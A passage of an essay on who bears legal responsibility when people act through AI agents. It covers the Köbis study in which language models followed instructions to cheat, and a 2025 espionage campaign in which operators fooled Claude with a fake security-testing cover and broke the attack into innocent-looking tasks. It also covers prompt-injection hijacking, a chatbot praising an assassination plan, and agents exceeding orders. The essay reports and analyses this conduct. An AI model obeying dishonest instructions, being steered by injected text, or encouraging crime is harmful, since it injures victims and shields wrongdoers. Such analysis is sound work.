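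Nobody can take points away from an AI agent, just as nobody could from the die, but the agent appears to make choices, as player B did. Oexl's result suggests that this appearance matters even when the choice doesn't affect how fair the outcome is. If so, an owner may escape more blame by calling his agent autonomous than by calling it software, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Cheating through a machine

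*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined the principal's own conduct. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so inflated reports earned them more. Some reported the results themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

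| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered the result of each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or an always-six set of examples | about 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

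To cheat using rules, a participant had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. A participant using the dial only had to express a preference for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer methods make cheating morally easier because people can avoid telling the machine how to cheat. The sales manager with his quarterly target is in much the same position.

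This explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules and had to spell out any lie. The researchers had not expected this drop. Delegating the task may itself make cheating easier, even when the instructions must be explicit.

Only 15% of participants who used the dial were counted as honest, but random settings would have produced a similar figure, about 14%, because only one of the dial's seven positions, at the extreme end, counted as honest. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into groups. But careless settings would raise the reported rolls too, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in honesty came from a wish to cheat.

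In a second study, participants could choose between reporting the rolls themselves and delegating the task. Among those who delegated, honesty rates were similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more people, but about half of the participants delegated whichever method they were offered. People who used the vaguer methods cheated more, but there is no sign that they sought those methods out as cover, which they would have to do for the agent to be a cutout in the full sense.

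In an additional experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how various agents had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. A principal who picks an agent this way gives no improper instruction.

### Which delegates comply

Most people instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write instructions for both a human and a machine. Participants described about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

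In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

Human and AI delegates differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human delegates complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although the researchers paid them to comply. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed these instructions 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

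Warnings reduced cheating mainly when they were specific. After a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, three of the four models still mostly cheated in the die task. The most effective message flatly prohibited misreporting die rolls, and the researchers had to append it to the participant's own instructions. An employer who foresaw a particular kind of cheating could add a similar prohibition to his staff's requests. But someone who wants to use an agent to hide his responsibility controls the instructions himself and would leave the prohibition out.

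These models are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. But the obstacles a principal faces will probably continue to differ between human and AI delegates. A human may refuse because he doesn't want to be dishonest, while a model's refusal depends on how its developer trained it and what the deployer added.

### From cents to crimes

All of this is weak evidence about serious crime. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and could have gained at most 25 more by cheating. Nobody risked prison or had to harm a person directly. A participant who would shift a dial for a few cents might never consider fraud, and a professional fraudster may feel no guilt for delegation to reduce.

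The receivers in the blame experiments knew that A had delegated and still punished him less, so the experiments also did not test whether delegation helps A escape detection. In a criminal investigation, the first difficulty may be finding out that A exists. Once investigators have found him, a court applies legal rules about responsibility, which may not match how students in Zurich assigned punishment points.

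Neither set of studies shows that observers blame a principal less when he acts through an AI agent. Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame but used people and a die as delegates, while Köbis and colleagues used machines but measured cheating. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and in their own experiments they had every instruction in writing.

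### The GTG-1002 campaign

A large espionage campaign in 2025 shows that an AI agent can be very useful to a wrongdoer but can also leave a lot of evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

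The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and kept the overall plan out of the separate sessions that carried out those tasks. The hypothetical errands to confirm facts about an organisation would hide their purpose from human workers in the same way.

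The cover story fit the work because real security testers take many of the same steps, with permission from the organisation they are testing. Nobody had given permission in this case, but Claude lacked that information, and a model cannot establish it from the conversation alone. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

Claude was therefore the operators' instrument and, to the extent that the deception worked, an unwitting intermediary. It was not a confused deputy towards the targets, because neither Claude nor its operators had legitimate authority over the targets' networks. Claude gained access by exploiting weaknesses and using stolen credentials.

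It is less clear that Claude was a cutout. Anthropic does not suggest that the group chose an AI agent to be harder to trace. The agent's speed, several requests per second at its peak, is enough to explain the choice. Using it also let Anthropic observe the operation, and the company spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. A false identity may have concealed who the operators were, but their use of the agent gave investigators more evidence.

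Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but the operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. Someone could misuse the estimate to argue that the AI was mostly responsible. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. That approval matters more for responsibility than the scanning that preceded it. The operators also had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

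Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated but published no evidence connecting it to the Chinese state. Companies may have good reasons to withhold that evidence, such as protecting their detection methods. Still, outsiders can assess Anthropic's account of how the operation worked much better than its claim about who was behind it.

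### The Trojan horse defence

The GTG-1002 operators directed their agent themselves, but an owner accused of a crime may claim that a stranger hijacked his agent. Indirect prompt injection makes this claim plausible, since strangers can sometimes steer an agent by writing something it will read. Courts have dealt with a similar claim about personal computers for more than twenty years.

In September 2001, an attack from the home computer of British teenager Aaron Caffrey severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. The prosecution claimed that he had aimed the attack at another chatroom user and hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said that other hackers had used a Trojan horse to take control of his computer, launch the attack and plant the evidence. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes the case as the first jury trial in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

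According to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003), both sides agreed that the attack came from Caffrey's computer. Examiners found attack tools on it but no trace of a Trojan. Caffrey's defence argued that a Trojan could erase itself, while the prosecution presented expert evidence that no such technology existed. The jury took three hours to acquit him unanimously.

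Caffrey's acquittal does not establish that there was a Trojan, because the jury had to acquit him unless it was sure he was responsible. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, complained that it is very hard to counter the argument that "someone else did it and ran away". He expected many similar defences. The defence had little success over the following decade, at least in American criminal courts.

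Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2005), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, accept that malicious software can disappear without leaving evidence. The prosecution in the Caffrey case therefore took a harder position than it needed to. The paper recommends looking for other signs of what happened, much as the police would look for forced entry if someone had fired a gun from a house. Programs that erase files often leave traces, such as a blank entry in the middle of an otherwise complete file table. The internet provider may also have recorded traffic that the suspect could not alter.

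Brenner and colleagues say that investigators who find malicious software should ask whether it ever ran and whether it could have done what the defendant blames on it. Eugene Pitts, an Alabama accountant, blamed a virus when prosecutors accused him of underreporting more than $630,000 of income. His explanation seemed doubtful because the virus had not affected any of the returns he filed for clients, but the jury acquitted him.

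The claim failed under examination in a more recent English case. In *R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025), an expert witness describes how he tested the claim of a man charged over indecent images of children that hackers had compromised his phones. The defence pointed to network activity on a day when the man was supposedly in custody, but the billing records showed activity that day only because of how phone companies group data on bills. A stolen password could not explain the images either, because the app that held them relied on control of a phone number.

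Ali then searched the phones for signs of intrusion and found only traces of the man's own web browsing about security and monitoring tools. He also found that the man had asked to join a group on the messaging app Telegram, and that the app had automatically downloaded most of the images others shared there. The police examiner agreed with Ali's findings. At trial the man accepted that nobody had hacked him and blamed friends instead. The jury convicted him on every count.

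The automatic downloads still mattered because the judge told the jurors that, for each count, they had to be sure the defendant had intended to download at least one image of the relevant category. Showing that a program acted on someone's device, and that no stranger controlled it, did not by itself prove what the owner intended.

### Evidence of a real hijacking

Brenner and colleagues wrote about personal computers, but their approach also applies to AI agents. An agent may even be easier to investigate, because whatever steered it probably passed through its context as text, which the deployer can save. The useful records are those that would differ depending on whether the owner's story is true.

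| Record | If a stranger hijacked the agent | If the owner invented the hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model read before the act | Contains outside text that could have prompted the act | Contains no such text, or text that the owner planted |
| The mail provider's or website's own copy of that text | Matches what the agent read and comes from someone unconnected with the owner | Is missing, or leads back to the owner |
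| The owner's instructions and settings | Give the agent a different task | May ask for the act, or show that he removed a safeguard just before it |
| The log of the bank or other service | Shows the agent's own credential | May show the owner's credential or his approval |
| The destination of the money or data | Benefits a stranger | Benefits the owner, perhaps through someone else |

None of these is conclusive alone. An owner who knows about prompt injection can send his own agent a hostile email from a new account, then present it as proof that a stranger took control. The agent's record would look the same as after a real attack. Investigators would need the mail provider's records to find out who sent the message, and the payment trail to find out who gained from it. Even then, a careful owner might conceal his role, and an attacker might send the money to the owner's account to frame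 him.

Rerunning the model on the saved text can also help. If the model makes the payment in 40 of 100 attempts with the suspicious email and in none without it, the email probably contributes to the payment. This would not show who wrote the email. If the model never makes the payment in the reruns, the owner's story could still be true, because the model's behaviour varies between runs and the deployer may have changed the model since.

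It also matters who can edit the agent's logs. If the owner can, an entry that supports his account is weak evidence, and a missing entry is hard to interpret. If the agent can, someone who really did hijack it could make it delete the evidence that would clear the owner. Logs that neither can edit are useful both to the owner and to anyone trying to hold him responsible.

Investigators can draw the wrong conclusion even from a log that nobody has falsified. In a second case that Ali describes, *R v M* (2026), a police tool had identified the defendant as the creator of several group chats. Ali examined the underlying database, used a different tool, and found that the man had created none of them. The police tool had probably misread the data, and both sides accepted Ali's conclusion. Labels in an agent's log need similar care, since a platform can record a request as human when software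 made it, as RentAHuman did.

### Shared credentials

Suppose a small company's director, its bookkeeper and its payment agent all use the same key to give orders to the bank. The bank receives an order to pay a stranger, and logs the key, the amount and the time. The director says that someone hijacked the agent, but he or the bookkeeper could have sent the order. The log would be the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from it which one happened.

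The agent's records might show that it called the payment tool at 14:02. If they don't, the order probably came from one of the two people, unless someone removed the entry. But if the director can edit those records, the bank's log is the only evidence beyond his control, and it does not distinguish his orders from the agent's.

Giving the director and the agent different keys would make the bank's log useful again for telling which of them acted. The director would also have to keep his key where the agent could not read it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could use it, and the log would wrongly record the action as his. Rasch (2004), who once led the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, recommended audit logs, strong authentication and access control in response to the Trojan horse defence, and all three apply here.

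Giving the agent and the director separate keys only partly establishes who is responsible for an order. If the bank's log shows the agent's key, the agent probably sent the order, but the director may have told it to. Investigators would still need the record of what the agent read and what the director asked it to do.

Sharing keys with an AI agent appeals to a principal who wants to be able to blame the agent for his own actions. It also hurts honest principals. A director whose agent made a payment because of a stranger's email would have trouble showing that he had not ordered it himself. Many companies share credentials for convenience, so the practice alone is weak evidence of bad intent. It would be more suspicious if the director had replaced separate keys with a shared one the week before the payment.

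### What a lower chance of attribution is worth

A simple calculation shows why a principal might value this uncertainty. Let d be the chance that the authorities discover the offence, a the chance that they then attribute it to him and prove it, and F the penalty. His expected penalty is

d × a × F

In an invented example, a fraud would bring in $40,000, the penalty is $200,000, and the authorities discover half of such frauds. If the principal commits the fraud himself, the chance of attribution is 80%. If he uses an agent with a shared key and editable logs, it is 20%.

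| How he commits the fraud | Chance of attribution | Expected penalty | Expected gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 80% | $80,000 | −$40,000 |
| Through an agent with a shared key | 20% | $20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Through an agent with separate keys and protected logs | 60% | $60,000 | −$20,000 |

Using the agent makes the fraud profitable on average, even though the stolen amount, the chance of discovery and the penalty stay the same. The principal breaks even when the chance of attribution is 40%, so protected logs can remove his expected profit without identifying him every time.

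The calculation assumes that he can estimate these chances, that he cares only about the average result, and that the agent succeeds. If the agent completed the fraud only 40% of the time, the expected takings would fall to $16,000. That is less than the expected penalty with a shared key, if the authorities pursue failed attempts as often as successful ones and punish them as heavily. If the model runs on its developer's servers, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, the developer's records might also raise the chance of attribution above 80%, in which case he would do better to act in person.

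A legislature could instead raise the penalty. With a 20% chance of attribution, the penalty would have to exceed $400,000, twice the original amount, to make the fraud unprofitable. If a stranger really had hijacked an owner's agent, the owner would face the same penalty if the court did not believe him, and with a shared key he would have little evidence to offer.

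## How the law treats acts done through others

The principal in that calculation faces a penalty only if the law holds him guilty of an act that someone or something else carried out. Criminal law is settled when the intermediary is an unwitting person. Suppose a woman posts a letter bomb and a postman delivers it to the victim without knowing what is inside. The postman has committed no crime, and the law treats the sender as if she had delivered the bomb herself.

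A student summary of criminal law from Oxford University Press uses this example to explain innocent agency, the doctrine under which the law treats someone who commits an offence through an innocent intermediary as having committed it personally. The intermediary may be innocent because he doesn't know the facts, or because he is insane or a young child. *Innocent Agency and Causation* (Williams, 1992) explains that the doctrine does not make the sender an accessory, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime. She is the perpetrator, because the postman has committed no crime for her to help with.

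The sender's state of mind still has to meet the definition of the offence. If she had honestly believed that she was posting a clock, neither she nor the person who delivered it would be guilty of murder. The doctrine also works badly for offences that only certain people can commit. An unmarried woman might trick a married man into a second wedding by telling him that his wife has died. He is innocent, but it is hard to say that she committed bigamy through him, because only a married person can commit it.

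### When one of the parties is an AI system

AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales. The Law Commission, which reviews the law there, points out in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute one. This causes little difficulty when a person deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime. If a man tells his agent to empty someone else's bank account and it does so, a court does not need to decide whether the agent was innocent, because he used it as he might have used any other program.

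Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reaches the same result by holding such a user guilty as an accessory or a conspirator. Neither label fits well, because an accessory needs someone else who commits the crime and a conspirator needs another person to agree with. It seems simpler to say that the user committed the offence himself.

A person who intends a crime and instructs an agent to carry it out is in the same legal position if the agent uses human workers. The JURIST commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* imagines someone who tells an agent to find out everything about a particular person's daily routine. The agent divides the job into harmless-looking errands for workers who never learn its purpose. The commentary identifies problems with prosecuting the agent, the workers or the marketplace, but the person who gave the instruction is a more obvious candidate.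 If he meant to stalk the victim, the unknowing workers are in much the same position as the postman.

An AI system can also encourage a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had replied with praise and reassurance. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement. The court had nobody to punish for the encouragement, but it could still punish Chail, who knew what he was doing.

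The hard case is an AI agent that starts a criminal plan nobody asked for and uses unwitting workers to carry it out. Innocent agency moves the blame from the workers to whoever directed them, but here that is the agent. The result resembles the case of the woman who thought she was posting a clock, except that the agent may have planned the harm in some detail.

One proposed answer treats agents as something between persons and things. The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law compares them to children, whom the law does not punish even if they commit a crime intentionally. Under its proposal, only the human principals would be punished, if they delegate to an agent carelessly or fail to build in a mechanism that makes it comply with the law. Unlike in ordinary innocent agency, the principal would not have to intend the crime.

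### What the worker knew

A worker's guilt depends heavily on his state of mind. Four couriers might each carry a sealed parcel of drugs. The first has been told it contains a birthday present and has no reason to doubt it. The second never thinks about the contents, although a careful person would have. The third realises the parcel might contain drugs and takes the job anyway. The fourth is almost sure it does, and when the customer starts to explain, he asks not to hear more.

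The first courier is simply deceived, and the second is at most negligent. The third is reckless, which in English law broadly means that he is aware of a risk and unreasonably takes it. The fourth is wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. English courts similarly let a jury infer that someone knew a fact if he suspected it and avoided asking because he did not want it confirmed.

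Whether recklessness is enough depends on the offence. English courts have required an accessory to know the "essential matters" of the crime, a phrase from a 1950 judgment that Krook quotes. The same judgment says the accessory need not know that those matters amount to a crime. So a worker who registers a hundred accounts under false names for a stranger may be guilty even if he does not know that this is fraud. A worker who phones a library to ask its opening hours would not meet the test, because he does not know the essential matters of any crime.

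The TaskRabbit worker tried to learn the truth by asking whether he was dealing with a robot, and he got a false answer. It would be strange to treat him more harshly than a worker who never asked.

Krook mentions wilful ignorance only in connection with workers, but it may be more useful against principals. The sales manager with the quarterly target is wilfully blind only if he believes it highly probable that the agent is lying to customers and avoids finding out. Giving a vague instruction does not by itself meet that test. If complaints about false claims arrive and he tells his staff to stop forwarding them, a prosecutor has evidence of both the belief and the avoidance.

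### Krook's scenarios

Krook describes three scenarios in his introduction and adds two more in his analysis. The three from the introduction are the most useful, because in each one something makes it difficult to charge the person at the top.

| Scenario | Who acted | Who knew | Who could be charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an agent to make him lots of money, and it sets up a pyramid scheme | The agent, and the people it hired to form a company and run meetings | Perhaps some of the workers, perhaps nobody | Workers who knew |
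| An anonymous user's agent organises a crime, and nobody can tell what the user wanted | The agent and its hired workers | Unclear, because the user may have ordered the crime or the agent may have gone beyond its orders | In practice, workers who knew |
| A user's agents recruit further agents, which hire people | Several agents, possibly from different developers, and workers who each see one part | The user, if he set the system up for crime | The user if he intended the crime, and workers who knew |

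In the pyramid-scheme example, the user returns to find the scheme running and is shocked. Krook concludes that he is not guilty because he never intended it, which is right for the period before he returned. If he then leaves the scheme running and spends the money, he knows the facts and can no longer rely on his initial surprise.

Some offences also require less than intention. The Law Commission gives an example in *AI and the Law* of a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest, and sends them without anyone checking. It is an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012 to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know about any particular statement, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. This could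 be difficult if the company had tested the system carefully and thought false statements very unlikely, but would be much easier if it had already seen the system make one. The prosecutor would also generally have to identify a particular person whose guilty state of mind the law can attribute to the company.

The anonymous user may have used a shell company or an openly available model that requires no account. Krook marks him as not liable, but if he ordered the crime, he is guilty under existing law and the police just haven't found him. Changing the definition of an offence would not help them find him, but better records might. Workers may have some of these records, since an agent's messages to a worker can show what its user asked for.

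With several layers of agents, the user's guilt also depends on what he intended. Someone who builds a network of agents to carry out a fraud is guilty however many agents pass the work along. The layers mainly make his intent harder to prove. They also weaken a case against any one developer, especially if the network combines models from several companies, and raise the chance of an outcome nobody intended.

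The additional scenarios cover a user who deliberately asks for a crime, whose guilt is clear, and a group of users who may each know only part of the plan. When an agent goes further than a criminal user asked, Krook would hold the user liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. The cases Krook relies on predate *R v Jogee* (2016), in which the UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention. The Oxford University Press summary follows *Jogee* in stating that a helper must intend that the other person commit the offence.

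Krook then counts the outcomes for four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in each of five scenarios, 20 in total. The party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. He takes this as proof of a clear gap, but five of the nine are for the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario. He also counts every innocent party toward the gap. If one guilty planner deceives three people into helping with a robbery, those three are not liable, and the law has dealt with the case correctly. A gap exists only where a serious harm occurs and no human is responsible for it, which is most likely in the pyramid scheme scenario if none of the workers knew.

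### Who should answer under new rules

Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves, partly because a user could just open a new session and start again. He proposes instead:

- intent-based offences for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards
- strict liability for users and workers for risks that are common knowledge
- liability for developers as companies, judged by their systems and policies and not by what one executive intended
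- strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause risks to society as a whole

Strict liability makes a person responsible for harm even if he neither intended it nor was careless. For users, Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, treating the release of an agent like letting an animal loose. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the damage it does whatever he knew about that tiger, while the keeper of a dog is liable, roughly speaking, only if he knew that it had a dangerous characteristic. Krook's version follows the dog rule, and he accepts that a user whose agent had never misbehaved before might escape liability.

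There is a reasonable case for holding users strictly liable for at least some of the harm their agents cause. Users set the goal, supply the money and credentials, benefit if the agent succeeds, and can narrow its permissions. But this better supports making them pay compensation than convicting them of crimes they did not intend.

The case for strict liability is much weaker for workers. Krook applies it to them in his introduction and conclusion, but argues for a milder standard in the section on workers, where he still requires knowledge for criminal guilt and expects courts to develop a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. His example is a worker who accepts a huge money transfer without asking questions.

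The reach of strict liability depends on what counts as a commonly known risk. If it is the risk that AI agents sometimes organise crimes, it covers every task an agent offers, including phoning a library. If it is the risk of a particular kind of task, such as passing on a stranger's money, most workers have some warning, and a duty of care would already cover those who ignore it. Strict liability would then add liability only for workers who took care and were deceived anyway.

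A worker may also be unable to bear the risk. Suppose one errand in a thousand serves a crime, the authorities discover every such crime, and the worker's fine is $5,000. The expected fine is $5 per errand, or half his pay if the errand pays $10. If the harmful errand looks like the others, he cannot lower this by being careful, so he can only refuse the work or ask for more money. A marketplace could spread the cost over many errands, and it can compare requests from the same account. So if anyone besides the person who ordered a deceptive errand is to be strictly liable for it, the marketplace seems a better choice than the worker.

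The best argument for holding unwitting intermediaries liable is deterrence. A plan that needs human help fails if nobody will give it, and prosecutors may find it hard to prove what a worker suspected. A law could address some of these concerns by requiring the worker to show that he took reasonable steps, as many strict liability offences do for businesses. The TaskRabbit worker might well pass that test, but a worker who agreed to receive a stranger's login codes without asking any questions probably would not.

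### The Air Canada chatbot

Civil law is mainly concerned with who should pay for a loss, so it can often hold a company liable without proof that anyone meant harm. The best-known ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after the death of a grandmother. According to the ruling, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

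Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The famous argument that the chatbot was its own legal person is therefore the tribunal's account of what the airline's position implied. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*).

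Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* lists the five elements of negligent misrepresentation that the tribunal found against Air Canada: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence, reliance by the customer, and a loss. Liability therefore depended on the airline's own failure to take reasonable care over its information, and did not extend to everything its chatbot might do. The decision comes from a small-claims body in British Columbia and concerns a wrong statement, not an agent that moved money or changed a record. It matters because the tribunal refused to let a company treat its software as a separate party. If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, any company could have avoided responsibility for promises it did not want to keep by making them through a chatbot.

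English law would probably reach a similar result, but it treats an AI agent differently from an employee. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that published its final statement on AI harms in August 2026. In the Taskforce's view, vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI tool because it requires another legal person who is liable. A bank whose clerk carelessly pays a fraudster may be automatically liable for the clerk's negligence. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, a victim may have to show that the bank itself broke a contract or was negligent in how it used the agent.

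There are exceptions. Some duties are non-delegable, which means that the person or organization that owes them remains responsible no matter who or what does the work. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is one, and the Taskforce thinks the hospital would probably be liable for an AI system's mistake even if it had used the system carefully. An employer may also be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool.

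The statement deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately, according to the summary in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It does not bind courts, though judges are likely to consider it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says a developer's liability becomes more likely as the system does more without human input. Advertising an agent's independence may therefore strengthen a liability claim against its developer.

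### Two statutes on blaming the machine or a stranger

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously in causing it. The statute creates no new ground for suing, so the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may also dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

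Suppose an accountancy firm's agent follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends him a client's records, and the client sues in California. The firm cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the stranger is to blame and that it could not have foreseen the attack. The client would reply that indirect prompt injection is well known and that the firm let the agent send email to any address. The statute therefore makes the dispute about the firm's precautions rather than the agent's independence, which seems right. It does not help a prosecutor, because it covers civil claims, and an accused owner can still raise the modern version of the Trojan horse defence.

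European Union law is firmer about holding a manufacturer liable when a stranger contributes to the harm, but it covers a narrower set of cases. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Its liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness.

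A home assistant might obey any instruction it finds in a calendar invitation, so a stranger could send one that makes it delete a family's photographs. If a court finds the assistant defective because it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, the manufacturer must fully compensate the family for the damage the Directive covers. It cannot deduct a share for the stranger's role, but it can try to recover the money from him. Without this rule, the family would have to find and sue an attacker who may be anonymous and have no money.

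The 1985 directive already contained the rule on third parties, but the rule now clearly extends to software and to attacks of this kind. However, the new Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. A company whose agent pays a false invoice cannot claim under it, and neither could Moffatt, who lost money on a ticket.

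Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law (Arnold & Porter, *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*). The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date, so in October 2026 the older regime still governs the products people already own, even in countries that have adopted their national law early. The EU has dropped a separate directive on AI liability. The United Kingdom is not bound by the new rules and keeps a regime based on the 1985 directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Law Commission has published a consultation paper on reforming that regime, including for digital products, as part of its *Product liability* review.

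### When responsibility goes missing or lands on the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap". People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could foresee, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Society then has to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their acts.

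The problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson used in 1980 about public officials, arises instead when people do control what happens but each controls only a small part. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* describes a medical diagnostic system in which one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it with data from a third, a fourth writes the surrounding software, and a healthcare provider uses it on patients. If the system misses a tumour, each can blame the others. The provider could stop using the system but had little say in its design, while the company that prepared the data influenced the system's behaviour but had no contact with patients.

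The law can do more when several parties share responsibility for a harm than when no one is responsible. Under the rule on material contribution, if several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, the injured person does not have to prove that any particular breach was necessary for the harm to occur. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI. But the rule requires a breach of duty, so it does not help the injured person if every company in the chain took reasonable care.

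The opposite mistake is to blame someone too much. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what went wrong. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to handle a confusing situation with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, because they had relied on automation.

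The workers in the anonymous-user scenario could easily become a crumple zone. Krook notes that they may be the only people the police can identify, which gives the authorities a strong incentive to hold them responsible. His proposal of strict liability would give the authorities a way to do so. Rules that require a person to approve an agent's actions can have a similar effect. An employee who has to approve hundreds of actions a day, and sees only the agent's summary of each, may be blamed for a bad payment they had no realistic chance of stopping.

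### Choices made before the agent acts

The main reply to the responsibility gap is that even if nobody could predict an agent's particular act, somebody exercised control earlier by deciding what goal, account access, and limits, if any, to give it. Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, makes this point in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, and adds that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in what its instructions left open. In the same article, the lawyer Joanna Smykowski doubts that a company can escape responsibility by saying that its AI acted on its own.

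Negligence law does not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact mechanism of an injury, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. Its makers designed it to avoid people, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. The injury could still be foreseeable, because it was always possible that a machine moving around a house might hurt a child.

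The reply is stronger for the agents in the earlier cases. People at Cline could have seen that it was dangerous to let a model run commands while it read text from strangers, even if they couldn't predict what an attacker would write. The availability of cheap controls also matters. If a deployer could have checked every payout against a list of approved accounts, a court can examine its choice not to.

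Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a related approach to intention. They argue that the law can attribute an artificial agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it, and give that conduct legal consequences, without treating the agent as a person. This would achieve most of the aims of proposals for AI personhood while leaving a human or a company to answer for the harm.

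Even when the law looks to people's earlier choices, some harms may leave nobody liable. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not negligent, and the child's family may recover nothing from them in a negligence claim. The Law Commission points out that this is not unique to AI, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often it happens and who bears the loss. A legislature that finds it unacceptable can require compensation or insurance even when nobody was at fault.

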